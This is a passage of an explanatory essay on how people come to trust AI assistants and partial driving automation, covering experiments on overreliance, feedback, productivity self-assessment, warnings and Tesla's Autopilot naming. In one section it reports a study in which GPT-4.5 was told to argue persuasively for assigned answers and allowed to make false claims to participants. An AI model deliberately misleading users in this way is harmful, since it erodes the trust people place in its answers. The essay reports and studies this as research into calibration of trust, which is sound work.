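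Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The increase was statistically significant when the chatbot was wrong and just missed the usual threshold when it was right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the significant result and suggest that warmth increases overreliance. But the two estimated effects were almost the same size, so the study gives no good reason to think that warmth increases agreement more when the chatbot is wrong. The warm chatbot's users were also not significantly less accurate, either overall or on the questions where it was wrong.

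A browser extension recorded which pages the 199 participants visited. Of these participants, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. Some people habitually check and others don't, but apparently little in the wrong answers made either group suspicious.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how an AI's answer affects whether people admit they don't have one of their own. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. Some could consult an AI, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically.

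The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese model, and the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong. The table shows how often people said "I don't know" or gave no real answer:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
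| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI gave right answers 27.5 per cent of the time, and people with it 9.2 per cent. The advice therefore led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps with wrong guesses. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

When participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, and people with AI got more answers right. In the second experiment, the confidence of people with AI was still 73.5, nearly twice the 37.7 of those without it. At these stakes, people who want to make money should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI thought so on average, so they had good reason to answer, but they were mistaken to believe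 the AI.

The people without AI were not especially cautious either. They answered about four in five questions, even though their average confidence was well below 50. At ten cents a question, they would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, compared with about 38 cents for the people with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose bad advice, because abandoning "I don't know" would have been sensible if the AI had usually been right. The design shows that people will readily adopt a plausible wrong answer on a subject they know little about, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, when most answers may be right. Several better-known models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, although all of those tested failed on the hardest question. If participants had used one of these models, the same willingness to accept an answer would probably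 have raised their scores.

The experiments also don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency, because all the AI's answers were fluent. Seeing any answer, even a badly written one, might have made people less willing to leave the space blank. Marcoccia and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, along with trust in AI and the persuasive effect of fluent wording. Repeating the experiment with the same wrong answers in halting, misspelt English would help separate these explanations.

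People may also follow an answer they don't believe. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants set up a computer's security with help from a chatbot. Four rated their trust in it very low but still used its advice to complete the task. One of them opened two firewall ports, then said the average person should not trust a chatbot to help secure a computer. The researchers concluded that people who don't understand a topic may fall back on an "expert voice" even when they don't fully trust it. So following a fluent answer is weaker evidence for the third premise than the confidence ratings are.

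### If the assistant is usually right

Defenders of fluent assistants could still argue that trusting fluent answers does users little harm when the assistant is nearly always right. Someone who believes everything an assistant writes will be right 98 per cent of the time if the assistant is. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that trusting every answer works well with a near-perfect model, which is why they made half the answers in their experiment wrong. The other experiments that showed people wrong answers also included far more of them than users of a good assistant would normally see.

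Carrying over habits from human conversation might even make people trust such an assistant too little. Suppose someone puts a question to strangers, half of whom know the answer. Of those who know, 80 per cent reply fluently. Of those who don't, 20 per cent do, and they are all wrong. The chance that a fluent reply is right is then:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

An assistant answers fluently whether it knows or not, so its fluent answers are right exactly as often as its answers in general. If the user keeps expecting 80 per cent, the result depends on the assistant:

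| Assistant's accuracy | User's expectation | User's average error | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30 points too high | 50 |
| 80% | 80% | None | 20 |
| 98% | 80% | 18 points too low | 2 |

In every row, the user thinks each wrong answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, so the fluency argument's conclusion is true throughout. But the best assistant gives only two wrong answers in a hundred, and the user's larger mistake is to doubt the 98 right ones. The argument is a reason to worry about overreliance only when the assistant is less accurate than a fluent person would be.

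The objection therefore justifies trusting an assistant for its accuracy, but not for its fluency. The same assistant would deserve just as much trust if it wrote clumsily. A user who judges by fluency cannot tell the first row of the table from the last. Mahowald and colleagues observe that formal competence appeared in models as small as GPT-2 and then levelled off, so even a small model can write well. Participants in the film experiments never learned which model they were using, and they could not have told from its prose that it was a poor choice for those questions. Experience may correct this reliance on fluency only slowly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant with a bad record still persuaded people in 61 per cent of the final trials.

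High average accuracy can also make it harder to notice the kinds of questions a system answers badly. In Carnegie Mellon's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and give a perfect answer with the right degree of confidence. The researchers found weaknesses when they asked chatbots to predict future events, such as the next Academy Award winners, or to identify hand-drawn pictures.

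Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions. It answers 95 everyday ones with 99 per cent accuracy and five obscure ones with 40 per cent accuracy. It gets about 96 of the 100 right, so accepting every answer looks like a good policy, but about three of its four mistakes are on the obscure questions. A knowledgeable friend would probably have hesitated over those five. The assistant answers them in the same tone as the rest, so the user has to recognise from the question itself that the answer is less reliable.

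AI systems may be less reliable on the questions that matter most. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven physicians scored four AI systems' answers to the kinds of questions that patients with diabetes ask. The systems explained facts and gave advice about daily habits well, but were consistently worse at reasoning about medication. The patients in the study said they would follow their doctor if the doctor and the AI disagreed. That is a useful safeguard when they have asked both, but a patient who has had months of good advice about diet may see no reason to phone the doctor when an equally well-written answer tells them what to do about a missed dose.

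## Whether users learn a system's limits from experience

People who can't spot a wrong answer from its wording might still learn, with enough use, how often an assistant is wrong and on which subjects, just as they learn how reliable weather forecasts and bus timetables are. Whether they can depends largely on what they find out after taking the assistant's advice.

### What a person needs in order to learn

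Users can learn a system's limits from experience only if they see the results soon and can trace them to the system. A plant operator who sets an automatic pump to 40 litres a minute and watches the gauge settle at 33 sees the result within seconds and can trace it to the pump.

Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave teaching for accountancy gets almost no feedback on whether the advice was good. The result takes years to appear, and it depends on the employer, the economy and the person's own effort. They will also never find out how the other career would have gone.

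Missing feedback can do more than leave users ignorant, because they may count every undiscovered mistake as a success:

error rate the user sees = true error rate × share of errors that come to light

If an assistant gets 15 per cent of tax questions wrong, but the user learns of only one mistake in five, the assistant will seem wrong 3 per cent of the time. The user may then trust it as if it were 97 per cent accurate, when it is 85 per cent accurate. More use won't correct this, since the other mistakes stay hidden.

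### Five conversations with an advisor

Cameron Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right.

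Participants then discussed five of their answers by text with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, asked it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to say false things. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the condition. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer.

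The table shows how often participants ended the fifth conversation by choosing the advisor's answer:

| Experiment and advisor | Told the right answers? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
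| 3: bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, and the last conversation was about the question each person was least sure of. The third had 420 participants and ended with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor was always wrong in that conversation. It also randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, which makes it the best test of whether feedback matters.

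Participants followed the advisor with a good record much more often than the one with a bad record, but only when they received feedback. Without it, they followed the consistently wrong advisor slightly more often than the helpful one (48 per cent to 38), though that difference could be due to chance.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much people should have learned from four answers. It assumes that every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand:

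expected accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (answers seen + 2)

An advisor with four right answers has an expected accuracy of 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent, and one with four wrong answers has 17 per cent. Participants in the third experiment who received feedback had also just learned that they got two of the four earlier questions wrong, despite feeling sure of all four answers. They therefore had good reason to defer to the advisor with the perfect record, even though it was wrong this time.

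The 61 per cent rate of switching to the advisor's answer in the first experiment is harder to justify. These participants had rated their confidence in their original answers at only 21 out of 100 on average, and Jones and colleagues calculated that people this unsure would switch about 40 per cent of the time by chance. After learning that the advisor had been wrong four times in a row, they should have switched less often than that.

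A good record also carried a risk. When the advisor in the first experiment had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded participants 96 per cent of the time. Feedback had taught them how good the advisor was in general, but this didn't help them recognise a particular wrong answer.

Trust was high from the start in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who had expected people to begin wary and become more trusting as the advisor proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, people went with GPT-5's answer in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. People seem to rely heavily on an assistant at first and cut back only when they see it fail, so failures they don't notice don't reduce their reliance.

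### What people noticed without feedback

Participants without feedback resisted some of the false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the advisor won 81 per cent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Yet by the fifth conversation, participants who had heard only falsehoods followed it as readily as anyone else.

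Jones and colleagues suggest that when the advisor disagreed, participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Across the experiments, 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so disagreement was weak evidence against the advisor.

The design also removed a clue that people often have, which is how often an advisor agrees with them. Someone who gets 70 per cent of two-choice questions right will agree with a perfect advisor 70 per cent of the time and with an always-wrong one 30 per cent of the time, so they could tell the two apart without seeing the right answers. In the experiments, however, the advisor agreed with each participant in two of the first four conversations, regardless of its record. The results without feedback are therefore most relevant to topics that users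 know little about.

Even with feedback, participants could not tell why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor thought it was about equally likely to be making honest errors and deliberately misleading them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The reason matters because an advisor that is bad at physics may still be good at cookery, but one whose makers have told it to mislead people should not be trusted on any subject.

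Unlike most assistants, GPT-4.5 in these experiments was trying above all to persuade, which probably made its bad record easier to overlook. Everyone in the first three experiments was a student, nobody earned money for right answers, and five conversations are very few. But participants who received feedback could learn the system's limits much more easily than most users can. They were given the right answer immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt, and it is easier to notice that an advisor is unreliable when it is wrong every time than when it is wrong one time in ten.

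### Bare hints and human advisors

In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a hint, a line that named an answer without arguing for it. Overall, participants chose the suggested answer in 17 per cent of the final trials with hints and 42 per cent of those with conversations, so the arguments had a large effect beyond that of naming an answer.

A good record increased acceptance of the two kinds of advice to a similar degree. With feedback, it raised acceptance from 21 to 67 per cent in conversation and from 6 to 25 per cent for hints. The odds of acceptance rose roughly eightfold in conversation and fivefold for hints, a difference that could be chance, although the gain in percentage points was much larger in conversation. People may therefore learn about an assistant much as they learn about a warning light, with the assistant's persuasiveness further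 increasing acceptance.

In the fourth experiment, a perfect record helped GPT-5 a great deal and human advisors hardly at all. This difference may reflect the quality of the advisors' explanations rather than a tendency to judge machines more strictly by their record than other people. The human advisors were other participants, who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them and often knew little about it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending the right answer, they made a false statement in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. People may give an advisor little credit for a right answer that is badly explained, so knowledgeable human advisors might have gained more from being right.

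### Stated and observed accuracy

Users may also have a published accuracy figure to compare with their own experience. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told lay people how accurate a model had been on test data, then let them see how it did in practice. The researchers measured how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's and asked how much they trusted it. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the observed accuracy could change how much the stated figure mattered.

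It makes sense for users' own experience to affect how much they trust a stated accuracy figure. The figure usually comes from far more questions than one person will ever check, but those questions may be unlike the user's own. Suppose a company reports 90 per cent accuracy and a user checks ten answers. If eight are right, the user has no reason to doubt the figure, because a system with 90 per cent accuracy will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. If only six are right, the user should suspect that the figure doesn't apply to their kind of question, because a system with that accuracy would get six or fewer right only about once in 80 such checks.

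People may need experience with a system to make sense of its stated accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an experiment on detecting deception, participants trusted a model more when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one of only 50 per cent, no better than chance. Explaining the 50 per cent as a frequency almost removed the effect. Seeing a few dozen of the model's predictions with the correct answers might do the same.

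### What an assistant does for one's own work

Users also have to judge whether an assistant saves them time or improves their work. They have plenty of experience with it, but they often don't know how the same work would have gone without it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

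The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. At these rates, a job that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken 96.

These developers could usually see whether their code worked. To tell whether AI had saved time, they also needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, but nobody can do a task for the first time both with and without AI. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours of work, and AI was available for roughly half. A difference of one-fifth is very hard to notice between two small sets of such varied tasks. Specialists in economics and machine learning were no better at guessing, and predicted that AI would cut the time by almost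 40 per cent.

The finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 per cent less, though both estimates were also consistent with a small slowdown. METR still thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

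The 18 per cent is close to the saving that developers wrongly believed they were getting a year earlier. If the figure is right, their belief became accurate because the tools improved, without the developers learning anything about their earlier mistake.

METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks from the study in case they had to do them without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer from the first trial described similarly holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. People who use AI for everything have a similar problem, because they no longer see what they could do without it.

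In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that once took days to build but was never very important. Users who correctly judge how much faster they work can therefore still overestimate how much they benefit.

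METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the common tendency to overestimate such gains. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, people can learn something about their own misjudgement from other people's results.

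### Misjudging an assisted score

Users can misjudge how good their work is, as well as how long it takes. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They got about 13 right, three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got about 17.

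Someone who believes that 85 per cent of their answers are right, when the true figure is 65 per cent, will check too little. If an error wastes an hour and a reliable check takes 15 minutes, the user expects to lose an average of 9 minutes per unchecked answer and so skips the check. The actual average loss is 21 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern even when participants could earn money by judging their scores accurately. Knowing how language models work in general may make people feel better able to use one without helping them recognize which of its answers are wrong.

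People sometimes underestimate themselves, however. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had AI with no other aid by 0.53. The differences between the experiment's five groups could have been due to chance. People in all the groups could also partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. So using AI does not always make people overconfident, and the earlier result may depend on the task or on having ChatGPT at hand during the test.

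According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than people realise. Asking the same question again in a new conversation can give users a little feedback even if they don't know the right answer. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are less informative, since the assistant may make the same mistake twice.

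### Automation that acts

People can often judge automation that only gives information even when they don't rely on it, as when a driver ignores a navigation app's route. Lee and See contrast this with automation that acts. While an operator runs a pump by hand, its automatic controller does nothing the operator can judge. This may be one reason trust did not fully recover in the pasteurisation experiments after a faulty controller began to work properly.

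This can turn small differences between people into large ones. For example, two operators may have almost the same opinion of a new controller, but only one thinks well enough of it to try it. That operator sees it work and comes to trust it, while the other learns nothing about it. A year later they may have opposite habits, although neither has evidence that the other's habit is wrong.

Software agents create the same difficulty, because a user who wants to know whether an agent can be left to answer customers has to let it answer some. With a draft email, the user can read it and throw it away. Lee and See describe exploratory behaviour, in which operators knowingly accept worse performance for a while to find out how the automation behaves. A user might begin by giving an agent customers with simple questions and complaints that would be easy to put right, but success with simple questions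 does not establish that the agent can handle a legal threat.

Users can explore an agent's limits more safely by having it prepare actions without carrying them out. A bookkeeper could let an agent draft 200 payments over a month while still making the real payments by hand. If four drafts are wrong and all involve foreign currency, the bookkeeper has learned how often the agent fails and on what kind of payment. The agent could then handle domestic payments while a person checked the foreign ones.

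This takes extra work for a month and can't reveal everything. Draft payments never bounce and suppliers never dispute them, so the bookkeeper doesn't see how the agent would respond to either problem. Delegation can also make it harder for users to judge how much it helps. Some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an agent worked on it.

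### Practice with known answers

If people lack feedback, an organisation can supply it by setting practice tasks with known answers. Law firms can use old research questions whose answers a partner has checked, and translators can use texts that a client has approved. Staff can try a task, decide whether to accept the assistant's answer, and immediately find out whether they were right. Lee and See recommend training people in how reliable a system is and showing how its past performance varied with the situation. They cite a study by Masalonis in which this kind of training helped people trust air-traffic decision aids more appropriately.

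The practice set has to be large enough for users to tell a more accurate assistant from a less accurate one. On average, an assistant that is 95 per cent accurate makes one mistake in 20 answers, and an assistant that is 85 per cent accurate makes three. But in any 20 answers, the weaker assistant has an 18 per cent chance of making no more than one mistake and so looking as good as the better one. In 100 answers, its chance of making no more than five mistakes, the better assistant's average, is only about 0.2 per cent.

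Few people will check 100 answers for practice, but ten colleagues can check ten each and share the results. Sharing is especially useful for rare errors. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 answers, most people who check ten will see no mistakes and may conclude that it makes none.

To teach people to recognise errors, trainers have to show them more errors than they would meet in normal work. A set of 20 right and 20 wrong answers gives people practice in telling them apart, but it could also convince them that the assistant is wrong half the time and lead them to reject good answers later. Trainees therefore also need to know the real error rate and to practise on a typical mix of tasks.

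Practice is also more useful if people can understand why an answer is wrong. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that trained people to distinguish deceptive texts from genuine ones before they used a model's predictions. Participants found the training useful, but could not understand why certain features pointed to deception. If people know that an assistant got a question wrong because it used last year's tax rates, they can look for the same error in other answers, whereas knowing only that it got the question wrong makes it harder to guess where else it will fail.

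In encouraging experiments by Jones and colleagues, four questions with immediate answers were enough to change how people relied on an advisor. But the experiments tested people straight after the feedback, so they do not show whether the lesson lasts. The lesson may also go out of date when the company updates the model. An organisation can check this by running the same practice tasks through the new version and comparing the results, provided it has kept the answers private. If the answers have appeared online, the new model may have been trained on them and do better on the practice tasks than on real work.

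Nobody can make a practice set for a question like whether to leave teaching for accounting, because nobody knows the right answer. But an assistant's advice will usually rest on factual claims, such as what newly qualified accountants earn or how long the exams take. A user can check a few of these in an afternoon to see whether the advice is based on sound facts, although it could still be bad advice.

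## What systems and their makers say about their limits

Users who rarely find out when a system was wrong depend more on what its makers tell them. Makers can describe a system before anyone uses it, through its name, advertising and manual. They can also display a constant warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", or have the system state how sure it is of each answer. Only these statements of confidence can help users decide which answers to check, because they can change from answer to answer.

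### What drivers understood by "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot combined a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, a standards body, classes such systems as Level 2, or partial automation, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. In 2016 Germany's motor transport authority asked Tesla to stop using the name Autopilot. Tesla replied that aerospace had long used the word, over decades, for a system that works under a pilot's direct supervision, according to Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV* (2016). That is fair to say of aviation, but pilots are trained to supervise an autopilot and most car buyers are not.

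The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them who made the systems or what the systems did. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33 per cent or fewer for names such as "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with "Autopilot", against 3 per cent for the other names. *What's in a name?*, the paper on this survey, accepts that a name alone can't teach drivers how to use a system, but argues that it should not mislead them.

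Another survey seems to contradict this one, but both could be right. Auto Express' *Tesla hits back at German regulators who say Autopilot is misleading* reports that 98 per cent of respondents understood that a driver using Autopilot must keep control at all times. A driver can know who is responsible for the car and still think it safe to let go of the wheel, just as many drivers know the speed limit and still think it safe to go a little faster.

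A system's name is only one of several influences on what users expect, and for people who drive the car every day it may not be the largest. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey that year of about 600 regular users of three systems. Among Cadillac Super Cruise users, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex.

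In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers trained 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to the same system in the same car, and neither version left out important safety information. The AutonoDrive group were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Driving the car did not correct the difference in expectations, and in some respects the difference grew.

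The researchers changed the name and the emphasis at the same time, so nobody can say how much the name contributed. Buyers usually encounter the two together anyway.

### What crash investigators found

The NTSB, which investigated the *Royal Majesty*, has also investigated several Tesla crashes. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot, and the car went under the trailer without its driver reacting. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also cites Autopilot's design, which allowed the driver to stop paying attention for a long time despite the manufacturer's warnings. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into a barrier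 at about 71 miles an hour while the driver was probably distracted by a phone game. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) again cites overreliance, along with ineffective monitoring of the driver. The board did not blame the name "Autopilot" in its findings of probable cause for either crash.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the name of Tesla's Autopilot may "invite drivers to overly trust the automation". It noted that rivals generally used more modest words such as "assist" and "team". NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive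 driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of these it was at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel more than 150 metres. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

The crash records are good evidence that drivers weren't watching the road, but they don't show why. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot's weak checks on attention and the way Autosteer switched off whenever the driver turned the wheel, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. People in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment stopped monitoring a predictable system whose name didn't overstate its abilities. So the evidence is fairly strong that the name "Autopilot" raised expectations, but much weaker that the name itself caused crashes.

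### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated the name as a question of advertising, considering whether Tesla's words misled buyers rather than whether they caused crashes. The DMV objected to "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports the judge's view that the company was "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings that December but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name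 before any suspension, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

Tesla avoided the suspension. By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had earlier changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada. But Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* reports that on 13 February the company had sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser.

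Tesla has also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the driver remains fully responsible, and Tesla now sells the system there as "Tesla Assisted Driving". But on its German web page Tesla still promises that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous", according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Drivers who base their expectations on this description will expect as much of the system as before.

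Makers of AI assistants face a similar problem. Microsoft and GitHub call theirs "Copilot", which sensibly suggests that the user is in charge. But an airliner's co-pilot is a fully qualified pilot who can land the aircraft alone.

Even a restrained description can raise expectations too far. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a university databases course a tutor built on GPT-4. Some students first read about the tutor's goals and the topics it would refuse to discuss, while others read an unrelated text. Reading the description raised students' ratings of how helpful the tutor would be by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, while reading the unrelated text raised them by 0.03. After using the tutor, students who had read the description lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, and the others by 0.83. The description gave the tutor's purpose accurately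 but left out how often the tutor was right.

### Warnings that never change

Because a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, it can't show users which answers to doubt, though it may lead them to trust an assistant less overall.

The assistant that gets 95 per cent of coding questions and 65 per cent of tax questions right has an overall accuracy of 80 per cent for a user who asks equal numbers of each. If that user trusts every answer at 90 per cent and the warning lowers this to 80 per cent, the user's expected calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero. But the AUC stays at 0.5, because the user still trusts right and wrong answers equally. The same warning might lower a second user's trust from 80 per cent to 70 per cent, which would make that user's calibration worse.

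A constant warning could still help indirectly by prompting people to look for other evidence. That evidence, rather than the warning, would then separate right answers from wrong ones, and the warning would help only while people acted on it.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual short one. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual one-line warning at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, showed a health conversation in which a chatbot responded badly, and explained what was wrong with the response. Some groups read about general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health, and some also read extra cards on how the models work. All participants then looked at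 the same five conversations with answers from GPT-5.2, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and filled in a questionnaire.

| | Short line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell by a statistically significant amount, and it fell more with the health-specific cards. The difference in confidence could be due to chance. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear effect on trust or confidence. Many participants wrote that they would be more careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

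The cards did make people somewhat more selective about which tasks they would use AI for. Compared with ordinary web search, AI became less attractive for medical questions and for help managing a condition such as arthritis, but not for companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle. This gain in functional specificity is coarse, since it would not help someone who asks two medical questions decide which answer to check.

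It is unclear whether the lower trust was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not compare trust with the accuracy of the answers, and every example on the cards was bad, which may have made bad answers seem common. One participant objected that the AI on the cards was much worse than any they had used. The study also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the short line has any effect.

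It is also unclear whether participants should have become more confident. Among those who saw only the short line, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the least informed participants' trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed participants. Becoming less sure is progress for someone who was wrongly sure about when to rely on an assistant. However, the questionnaire measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether they decided well.

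Bo and colleagues did measure decisions, in an assignment that 199 students completed. Students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answer with help from a tutor that often handled the question badly. For half the students, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder to check it. Revising lowered scores by an average of 0.10 on a question worth one mark, while students became more confident in their answers. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

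When advice is mostly bad, anything that makes people follow it less will raise their marks. The same reminders might have lowered students' marks on a question that the tutor understood. Students who saw reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean that they asked more careful questions as well as discounting its advice. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect could wear off, and the study covered only one assignment.

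Students were not keen to check the tutor's answers. Several asked for citations or a percentage confidence for each answer, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student.

### Confidence stated with each answer

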